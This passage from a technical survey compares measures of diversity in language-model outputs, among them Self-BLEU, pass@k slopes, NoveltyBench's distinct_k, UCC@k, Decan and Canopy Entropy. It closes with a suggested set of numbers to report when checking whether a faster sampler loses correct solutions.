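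The measures do better when solutions are not deliberately paraphrased. Lee and colleagues tested Self-BLEU and four other measures on pairs of solution sets, each containing four correct solutions. The measures were fairly reliable at scoring a set with two approaches as more diverse than a set with one, but much less reliable at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. Self-BLEU may therefore detect a model's collapse to a single approach but miss the gradual loss of approaches from a model that uses several.

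### Higher pass@8 with lower n-gram diversity

A real sampler can find more correct answers while its text becomes more repetitive, as Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, found. Their baseline, ε-sampling, removes every next token whose probability is at or below a cut-off, set to 5% in the main tests, and draws at random from the rest. The remaining choices form a tree, in which each complete path is a possible answer. Random sampling often follows the same path twice, so the team replaced it with a search:

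1. Follow the most probable token at every step to produce the first answer.
2. Among all the branches not yet taken, choose the one with the highest probability from the start of the answer.
3. Complete that branch with the most probable tokens.
4. Repeat until there are k answers, dropping a branch if ten tokens in a row match an earlier branch from the same point.

The team measured diversity as the share of 10-grams that are unique. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, random sampling had much higher 10-gram diversity than the search at cut-offs below 30%. The search still had higher pass@8, and its relative gains were largest at low cut-offs.

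The next table gives the HumanEval results at the 5% cut-off. The slopes run from k = 2 to k = 8.

| Model | Random, pass@2 | Random, pass@8 | Random, slope | Search, pass@2 | Search, pass@8 | Search, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32.93 | 47.56 | 7.3 | 38.41 | 52.44 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.56 | 88.41 | 7.9 | 79.88 | 87.20 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.17 | 88.41 | 7.6 | 76.83 | 89.02 | 6.1 |
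| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.80 | 54.88 | 8.5 | 41.46 | 59.76 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.49 | 75.61 | 10.1 | 59.15 | 78.66 | 9.8 |

The search has higher pass@8 on four of the five models but a lower slope on four of the five. For the smallest model, the slope agrees with the n-gram measure, but the level of pass@8 does not. The search helps most when there are few attempts. On the 7B model, it is 7.3 points ahead at k = 2 but 1.2 points behind at k = 8.

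Li and colleagues suggest that n-gram diversity measures changes in form, which don't necessarily make a correct solution more likely. The search also reuses the beginning of an old answer for each new one, so some repetition is expected. Li and colleagues define their measure for a single string and do not specify whether they joined the eight answers before counting, so the lower score could come from overlap between answers or repetition within them.

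These gains are small in absolute terms. The smallest model's 4.9-point improvement amounts to eight of HumanEval's 164 problems. The search is also deterministic, so its answers are not independent samples and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not apply to them.

Forcing answers to diverge early can lower pass@8. On Llama 3.2 1B, a version of the search that always branches at the earliest available position had a pass@8 of only 46.95%, well below both the main search and random sampling.

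### Do diversity and pass@k rise together?

Diversity and pass@k often rise together across models. *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families on maths, programming and maze puzzles. For each task, it measured diversity on 50 problems and pass@1 and pass@10 on another 50.

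They scored diversity only among correct solutions, using edit distance for the mazes and embedding distance for the other tasks. Their main score comes from the eigenvalues of a graph that links similar solutions, but it simplifies to

1 + (M − 1) × average difference between two solutions

where M is the number of solutions. It runs from 1, when all are identical, to M, when all are completely different.

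The correlation with performance was positive in five of the six combinations of task and pass rate, and more stable for pass@10 than for pass@1. Part of it may be an artefact, because every model needed the same number of correct solutions for each question and the team filled any shortfall by duplicating existing ones. A weaker model with only two correct solutions would look repetitive because of the copies. A correlation with pass@10 also does not establish a correlation with the slope, since stronger models tend to score higher at every k.

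Their training experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned four models with one to eight billion parameters on either the most varied or the least varied correct solutions to the same questions. Training on the most varied solutions raised pass@10 by an average of 6.2 points more than training on the least varied, but raised pass@1 by only 0.65 points more. The average slope from k = 1 to k = 10 was therefore steeper by about 1.7 points per doubling of k.

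Different approaches can help because they fail on different problems. Suppose one approach solves a problem 80% of the time and another solves it 20% of the time. At least one of two attempts succeeds 96% of the time if both use the first approach and 36% if both use the second, which averages 66%. With one attempt from each approach, the figure is 84%, although single attempts succeed 50% of the time on average in both cases. This fits the larger gains that Lee and colleagues found for sets of solutions with several approaches when the number of solutions was fixed.

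Variety from a higher temperature is less useful. When Li, Yang and their co-authors raised the temperature of one fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B model from 0.7 to 1.2, its pass@10 on programming problems rose from 62.0% to 65.8%, but its pass@1 fell from 40.3% to 34.8%. More than half of the increase in the pass@k slope came from the fall in pass@1.

Lexical diversity may not change steadily with temperature. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports n-gram diversity for ε-sampling on QASC, a question-answering data set. Diversity was 0.63 at temperatures 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, then rose to 0.75 at 1.5 and 0.98 at 2.0. Accuracy was lower at these two higher temperatures. A correlation between lexical diversity and performance can therefore depend heavily on which temperatures a study includes.

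### Reading agreement and conflict

Agreement between the measures is more convincing when the extra variety comes from correct answers. In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce correct solutions that differ from the others in the same group. On MATH-500, this improved Self-BLEU, pass@16 and a judge model's diversity rating.

They also compared the full method with four altered versions. The version that did not tie diversity to correctness had the second-highest judged diversity of the five, at 2.47 against 2.58 for the full method, but the lowest pass@16, at 60.7% against 66.5%. The other four ranked in the same order on both measures.

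But agreement between the slope and a measure of wording can still mislead. Lee and colleagues tested DIVER, a training method that adds a reward for correct solutions with low BLEU overlap with the rest of their group. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Average rise per doubling of k | Distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
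| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 7.3 | 1.79 |
| DIVER | 28.2% | 65.9% | 7.5 | 1.52 |

The pass@k slope was slightly steeper with DIVER, and the variety of wording increased between steps 25 and 100 of its training. But the model used fewer approaches, according to a judge model that had agreed with human labels on 85% of solution pairs. About 81% of the gain in variety of wording came from pairs of solutions with the same approach. The pass rates and the number of approaches come from different sets of problems, so the comparison is not exact. The model may have solved more problems while using fewer approaches on each.

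Once the gaps are too large to be chance, the combination of results suggests what to check next:

| Pattern | Likely explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope, higher Self-BLEU | Different answers in similar wording, or less reliable first attempts | Whether pass@1 fell or pass@k rose at the largest k |
| Flatter slope, lower Self-BLEU | Rewording, nonsense, or more reliable first attempts | Pass@1, and Self-BLEU among passing samples only |
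| Higher pass@k at every k, higher Self-BLEU | Better answers built from similar text | Whether the lead survives at larger k |
| Steeper slope, lower Self-BLEU and Self-MAUVE | More varied solutions, or a higher temperature that also adds errors | Pass@1, and the number of approaches among correct samples |
| Flatter slope, higher Self-BLEU and Self-MAUVE | Lost solutions, or fewer wrong answers | Pass@k at the largest k |
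| Self-BLEU and Self-MAUVE in conflict | Different sensitivity to wording and meaning, or noise in Self-MAUVE | Repeated splits, and the texts in a few clusters |

The SQuADv2 result fits the pattern in the table's top row. Compared with full-step sampling, the new indicator scored 0.55 points lower with one sample but 3.28 points higher with eight. Most of the steeper slope therefore comes from better replies among the later attempts rather than from the lower one-sample score. Because F1 depends on wording, those replies may contain better answers or just match the reference more closely. Reading the best reply from each sampler on a few dozen questions would help show which.

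## Measures that count distinct good answers

Counting distinct good answers takes into account both what the samples contain, which the pass@k slope leaves out, and their quality, which Self-BLEU and Self-MAUVE leave out. It requires a quality check and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. The count is only as reliable as that rule, and some newer measures use a model's probabilities or embeddings instead.

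### Sorting answers into classes

In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user would benefit from seeing both. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The team wrote 100, which ask for random choices, facts with many valid answers, creative writing or opinions, and used GPT-4o to select the other 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations.

The software takes a model's samples one at a time, and a classifier compares each with a randomly chosen member of each existing class. The sample joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. distinct_k is the number of classes among k samples.

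For example, five GPT-4o samples naming a Fields Medal winner gave Maryam Mirzakhani four times and Terence Tao once, so distinct_5 is 2. All five samples recommending a car chose the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, so distinct_5 is 1. Eight people answering the same car question chose eight different cars.

A second score, utility_k, also takes quality into account:

utility_k = Σ 0.8^(i−1) × newᵢ × uᵢ / Σ 0.8^(i−1), for i from 1 to k

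Here newᵢ is 1 if sample i starts a new class and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is its quality from 1 to 10, according to a reward model. The 0.8 is an assumed chance that the user will ask for another answer, so later samples count for less. If both Fields Medal winners have a quality of 8 and Tao comes second, as in the example, utility_5 is 4.3. If Tao came last, it would be 3.4, even though the set of answers is the same. Averaging over many random orders removes this effect.

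These are some of the results for ten samples at temperature 1:

| Model | distinct_10 | utility_10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Small models usually gave more distinct answers than larger ones from the same family. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most, but many were poor, so its utility is low. A model that repeated one perfect answer ten times would score 2.2 for utility, only slightly less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All 20 models tested are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

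The team also tried asking three of the models to be original, which increased diversity only slightly. When these models could see their earlier answers and had to give a new one, they roughly matched the diversity of eight people. The models could therefore produce other answers, but independent samples seldom contained them.

The classifier is the weak point. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained the classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix, and its F1 score as 0.811 in both. With only 100 test pairs, either accuracy figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

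Errors of this size could distort the count badly. If the classifier got 20% of comparisons wrong, independently each time, ten equivalent samples would form about 2.0 classes on average, and ten different samples only about 5.5. The scores of 1.76 and 6.74 in the table lie outside this range, so the classifier must make fewer errors than that on at least some prompts.

The quality score depends on the reward model. In December 2025, the developers of Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests, repeated the test by Zhang and colleagues on GPT-4o mini with a smaller reward model. They got almost the same distinct_10 (2.62 against 2.65), but utility_10 rose from 3.11 to 3.55. That change is larger than the original gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

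### Diversity coverage

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, use the same classifier and reward model but remove the effect of order. Their measure, diversity coverage, compares a set of B answers with the best possible set of that size:

diversity coverage = sum of the quality scores of the distinct answers / (B × highest possible quality)

The five Fields Medal answers would score (8 + 8) / (5 × 10) = 32% in any order. The team also checked the classifier on 100 pairs from another data set, where it was right 88% of the time but had a lower F1 score of 0.735.

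In a comparison of 18 open-weight models with 50 answers per prompt, the best single model scored 23.8% on the WildChat prompts. Choosing the best model for each prompt would have raised this to 33.0%, and a program trained to predict which model to use reached 26.3%.

Because the score is a sum, many mediocre answers can outweigh a few excellent ones. Fifty distinct answers with a quality of 2 score 20%, the same as ten with a quality of 10. The top model on the WildChat prompts was OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest tested. An average of 42.6 of its 50 answers were distinct, but their average quality was only 2.9 out of 10. It is therefore better to report the number of distinct answers and their average quality alongside the combined score, as the paper does for its main comparison.

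Diversity coverage can't be compared directly with the NoveltyBench scores. Liu, Xu and their co-authors asked each model to list as many answers as it could, so the model could see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. NoveltyBench instead tests what a user gets from running the same prompt again.

Neither distinct_k nor diversity coverage shows how often each answer comes up. Ten samples split five and five between two answers have the same distinct_10 as ten split nine and one. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, use entropy to take frequency into account. They report two numbers:

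- Validity is the probability that an answer is valid.
- Diversity is exp(H) / |V|, where H is the entropy of the valid answers in natural-log units and |V| is the number of valid answers that exist.

The effective number of answers, exp(H), is 2.0 for the even split and 1.4 for the uneven one. If the task is to roll a 20-sided die, dividing these by the 20 valid answers gives diversity scores of 10% and 7%. When asked for a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile", which is valid but not diverse. Scoring validity and diversity separately prevents wrong answers from raising the diversity score. However, the number of valid answers is rarely known outside simple tasks, and a small sample tends to make the effective number too low.

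### Counting distinct correct solutions

UCC@k, short for Unique Correct Count, applies the same idea to tasks with a verifier. Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, introduced it because pass@k gives no extra credit for finding a second correct solution. They draw n samples for a problem, group the correct ones into clusters and calculate

UCC@k = Σⱼ [1 − C(n − sⱼ, k) / C(n, k)]

where sⱼ is the number of samples in cluster j. Each term is the pass@k estimator applied to one cluster, so it gives the chance that k of the n samples include at least one from that cluster. The sum is the expected number of distinct correct solutions among k samples.

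Suppose five of ten samples are correct and k is 3. Pass@3 is 0.92 no matter how similar the correct solutions are. UCC@3 is also 0.92 if all five belong to one cluster, but it rises to 1.13 if four belong to one cluster and the fifth to another, and to 1.50 if each belongs to its own cluster.

At k = 1, UCC@k equals pass@1, because a single sample can contain at most one solution. The paper warns that UCC@k mostly reflects correctness when k is small, and focuses on k = 32 and above.

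The measure can reveal differences that pass@k misses. On MATH-500, models trained with GRPO and with a related method called GPG had similar pass@1 scores (70.0% and 69.0%) and pass@256 scores (90.0% and 90.4%), but their UCC@256 scores were 16.2 and 73.3. The paper's own training method, QUATRO, scored 97.2. At k = 256, QUATRO scored highest on five of the six benchmarks, but GPG beat it on AIME 2025, 11.6 to 10.4.

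The paper describes the clusters as groups of solutions with the same meaning, but it forms them with TF-IDF cosine similarity, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. A reworded solution can therefore count as new, so the average of 97 distinct solutions per problem probably overstates the number of different methods.

The growth of the scores with k supports this. QUATRO's UCC on MATH-500 was 13.2, 25.7, 50.0 and 97.2 at k = 32, 64, 128 and 256, nearly doubling each time k doubled. These values closely fit an average of about one large cluster per problem plus 96 solutions out of 256 that match no other. By comparison, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* found fewer than two distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions. The formula is sound, and researchers could apply it to clusters based on method instead of wording.

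UCC@k also rises with accuracy, even when the mix of methods stays the same. Suppose two models each use one method for 80% of their correct solutions and a second method for the rest. If one model is right half the time and the other is always right, their expected UCC@4 scores are 1.21 and 1.59. Counting the distinct methods among four *correct* samples instead gives 1.59 for both. Ecologists use the same correction, called rarefaction, to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes.

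### Predicting one answer from the others

If a model has read nine answers and can easily predict the tenth, the tenth adds little. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, turned this idea into a score called Decan, which needs no classes. It uses a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant:

1. Give the base model the prompt and all n answers in a random order.
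2. Measure how surprising it finds the last answer, in bits per byte. An answer it can predict perfectly costs 0 bits.
3. Repeat with other random orders and average the results to get aₙ.
4. Score each answer with only the prompt in view. If the average surprise is h bits per byte, the coherence is C = 2^(−h).
5. Multiply the two: Decan = C × aₙ.

The coherence term, C, penalises nonsense, which is always hard to predict. Suppose the answers in two sets each take 1 bit per byte to encode on their own, so C is 0.5 for both sets. In the first set, the last answer still takes 0.8 bits per byte given the others as context, so the set scores 0.40. In the second, the answers are rewordings of one story and the last takes only 0.1 bits per byte, so the set scores 0.05. A set of random strings that take 6 bits per byte in any context scores 6/64, or 0.09.

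The team tested Decan on McDiv, the larger collection of human-written sets from Tevet and Berant's content test. The table shows the percentage of sets that each measure correctly classified as high or low in diversity, using its best cut-off. Guessing would get about 50%. In the matched sets, the variety of wording does not indicate the variety of content.

| Sets | Measure | Continuations | Replies | Story endings |
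|---|---|---|---|---|
| All McDiv | Decan | 84.6 | 72.4 | 71.7 |
| All McDiv | Sentence-BERT | 89.7 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| All McDiv | Distinct n-grams | 74.6 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Matched | Decan | 78.5 | 64.9 | 63.4 |
| Matched | Sentence-BERT | 85.0 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Matched | Distinct n-grams | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.0 |

Decan detects some differences in content that word counts miss. But it did worse than Sentence-BERT on every task, and on the full collection it also did slightly worse than the n-gram measure for replies and story endings. These results may be too favourable, because the team chose the formula after seeing how it performed on this benchmark.

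The score also depends on the base model. In a test with artificial answers, GPT-2 correctly scored a coherent set with three kinds of answer above a scrambled set (0.26 against 0.19). Qwen2.5-3B, a stronger model, reversed the order (0.19 against 0.29) because it had learned the three kinds of coherent answer, so the last one was no longer surprising.

Length also complicates the measurement, because later parts of a text are usually easier to predict. When Khoriaty and colleagues compared training stages of OLMo 2 7B, they cut all answers to a prompt to the same number of bytes and dropped the prompts where this left fewer than 50 bytes, which removed 111 of 300. On the 150 remaining prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Decan fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33 after fine-tuning on example answers and 0.28 at the end of training.

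### Canopy Entropy and output length

Canopy Entropy includes the length of outputs, which most measures treat as a nuisance. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) represents all the outputs a model could write as a tree, with a branch at each step for every possible next token and for stopping. Canopy Entropy adds up the entropy of the model's probabilities for these branches over all the steps of a sample, then averages the totals over samples and prompts.

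They prove that this average equals the joint entropy of the output's length and content:

Canopy Entropy = H(length) + H(content given length)

Suppose one model picks one of eight equally likely words and stops. Another writes three words, with two equally likely choices for each. Both have eight possible outputs and a Canopy Entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. A measure of choices per token would give 8 for the first and 2 for the second.

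The distinction matters when training makes answers longer. The paper compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions, using 100 samples for each of 100 prompts per task. It also reports the branching factor, which is roughly the effective number of choices per token. These are the results for stories:

| Model | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, trained | Canopy Entropy, base | Canopy Entropy, trained |
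|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 445 | 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

The trained models had far fewer choices at each token. For Gemma, longer stories more than made up for this, and its total entropy rose by 29%. On maths, coding and sentence completion, Canopy Entropy fell for all three models. Part of the difference between base and trained models on stories may arise because the base models often continued the prompt briefly instead of writing a story.

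Canopy Entropy counts different token sequences, so a model that keeps rewording the same plot gets a high score. The team therefore also used embeddings to measure how far apart the outputs were in meaning. Entropy per token predicted this distance much more strongly in the trained models than in the base models, even after adjusting for length, so the same entropy can correspond to different amounts of variety in meaning. None of these numbers measures correctness.

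The calculation also needs the model's probabilities at every step, which many commercial APIs do not provide in full. It assumes that the model generates text from left to right, so it does not apply directly to a text diffusion model such as LLaDA.

### Testing measures on prompts of known breadth

"Name a river" has more valid answers than "Name a river in Brazil", so a good measure should usually give a higher score to samples for the first prompt. In *Generation space size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) built GSSBench from 9,300 such pairs of prompts. They created the pairs in six ways, including adding requirements to a prompt, combining several tasks into one and varying the length of a list to choose from.

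They tested eight measures on five models with up to eight billion parameters, with 10 samples per prompt. The table shows each measure's average accuracy over the five models. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Measure | What it uses | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore, output version | Embeddings from a separate model | 65% | 59–75% |
| EigenScore, averaged version | The model's internal states, averaged over tokens and layers | 64% | 59–72% |
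| Lexical similarity | Similarity between the sampled texts | 59% | 52–67% |
| Energy | The model's raw token scores | 53% | 43–59% |
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities of groups with the same meaning | 52% | 48–58% |
| EigenScore, original version | The model's internal state at the last token | 52% | 49–57% |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 50% | 40–60% |
| Length-normalised entropy | Token probabilities | 50% | 42–61% |

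EigenScore represents each sample as a point in an embedding space and takes the logarithm of the determinant of the points' covariance matrix. The score is high when the points spread out in many directions. In two dimensions, variances of 4 and 1 give ln(4 × 1) = 1.39, while variances of 2.5 and 2.5, which have the same total, give ln(2.5 × 2.5) = 1.83.

The original version, which uses only the last token, did little better than guessing, while the averaged version did much better. MAUVE's standard embedding also comes from the last token, so this result is another reason to doubt that Self-MAUVE's default settings capture the content of a whole answer.

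Even the best measures were wrong on about a third of the pairs, but some of these errors may be due to the test itself. A model that always names the Amazon has no more variety for "Name a river" than for "Name a river in Brazil", so even a perfect measure would fail to rank the prompts as expected. Yu and colleagues also point out that the test ignores correctness, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer can look well calibrated. They did not test Self-BLEU, Self-MAUVE or distinct_k, and ranking prompts for one model is a different task from ranking samplers on the same prompts.

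### A reporting set for one evaluation

Suppose a team wants to know whether a faster sampler loses correct solutions on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The team draws 32 samples per problem from each of the old and new samplers, at the same temperature and length limit. Generating these 32,000 samples is likely to use more compute than any other step.

| Numbers to report | Settings | Extra cost |
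|---|---|---|
| Pass@k at every k, the slope, and an interval for the difference | k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with a bootstrap over problems | Running the verifier on 32,000 samples |
| Cover@τ, the share of problems solved at a given success rate | τ = 0.2 and 0.8 | Almost none |
| Distinct approaches among correct solutions | Four correct samples per problem from each sampler | Up to 6,000 comparisons by a judge model, plus about 100 pairs labelled by hand |
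| Pairwise Self-BLEU among correct solutions | The same four samples, cut to equal length | Up to 12,000 quick text comparisons |
| Average length and share of answers cut off | All samples, with correct ones also shown separately | Almost none |

Pass@1 and pass@16 show whether a change in the slope comes from one of them or both. The third and fourth rows use only correct samples, as Rath and colleagues did, and the same number from each sampler, so that differences in accuracy don't distort the comparison.

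This control excludes problems for which either sampler has fewer than four correct samples. A sampler that solves a problem 10% of the time gets only about three correct samples out of 32 on average, so many of the hardest problems are excluded. The team should state how many problems remain and rely on pass@16 for the excluded ones.

The judge should receive the full solutions, because truncating them could remove the step that distinguishes two methods. It can be tested on 100 pairs in which one solution is a rewording of the other. If it labels 20 of these pairs as different approaches, a small difference between the samplers' counts is weak evidence that their diversity differs.

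For tasks without a right answer, the 100 hand-written NoveltyBench prompts can replace the maths problems. Drawing ten samples per prompt from each of the two samplers gives 2,000 answers. The team would report distinct_10 and the average quality of the distinct answers separately, and add diversity coverage if it needs a single score. Evaluating the answers takes 2,000 reward-model scores and at most 9,000 classifier comparisons.

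The remaining measures are optional. Decan could provide a second check on the open-ended prompts, but with 25 random orders of the answers it would require 5,000 passes through a base model, each covering all ten answers to a prompt. Canopy Entropy is useful mainly for comparing left-to-right models whose outputs differ in length, and repeating the published design requires 10,000 samples per model for each task. Self-MAUVE adds little once the answers have been grouped into classes.

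To detect a slope difference as small as a quarter of a point on HumanEval, the team would need about 250 samples per problem, roughly eight times as many as in this design. The judge's workload would barely change, because it would still compare only four correct solutions per problem.
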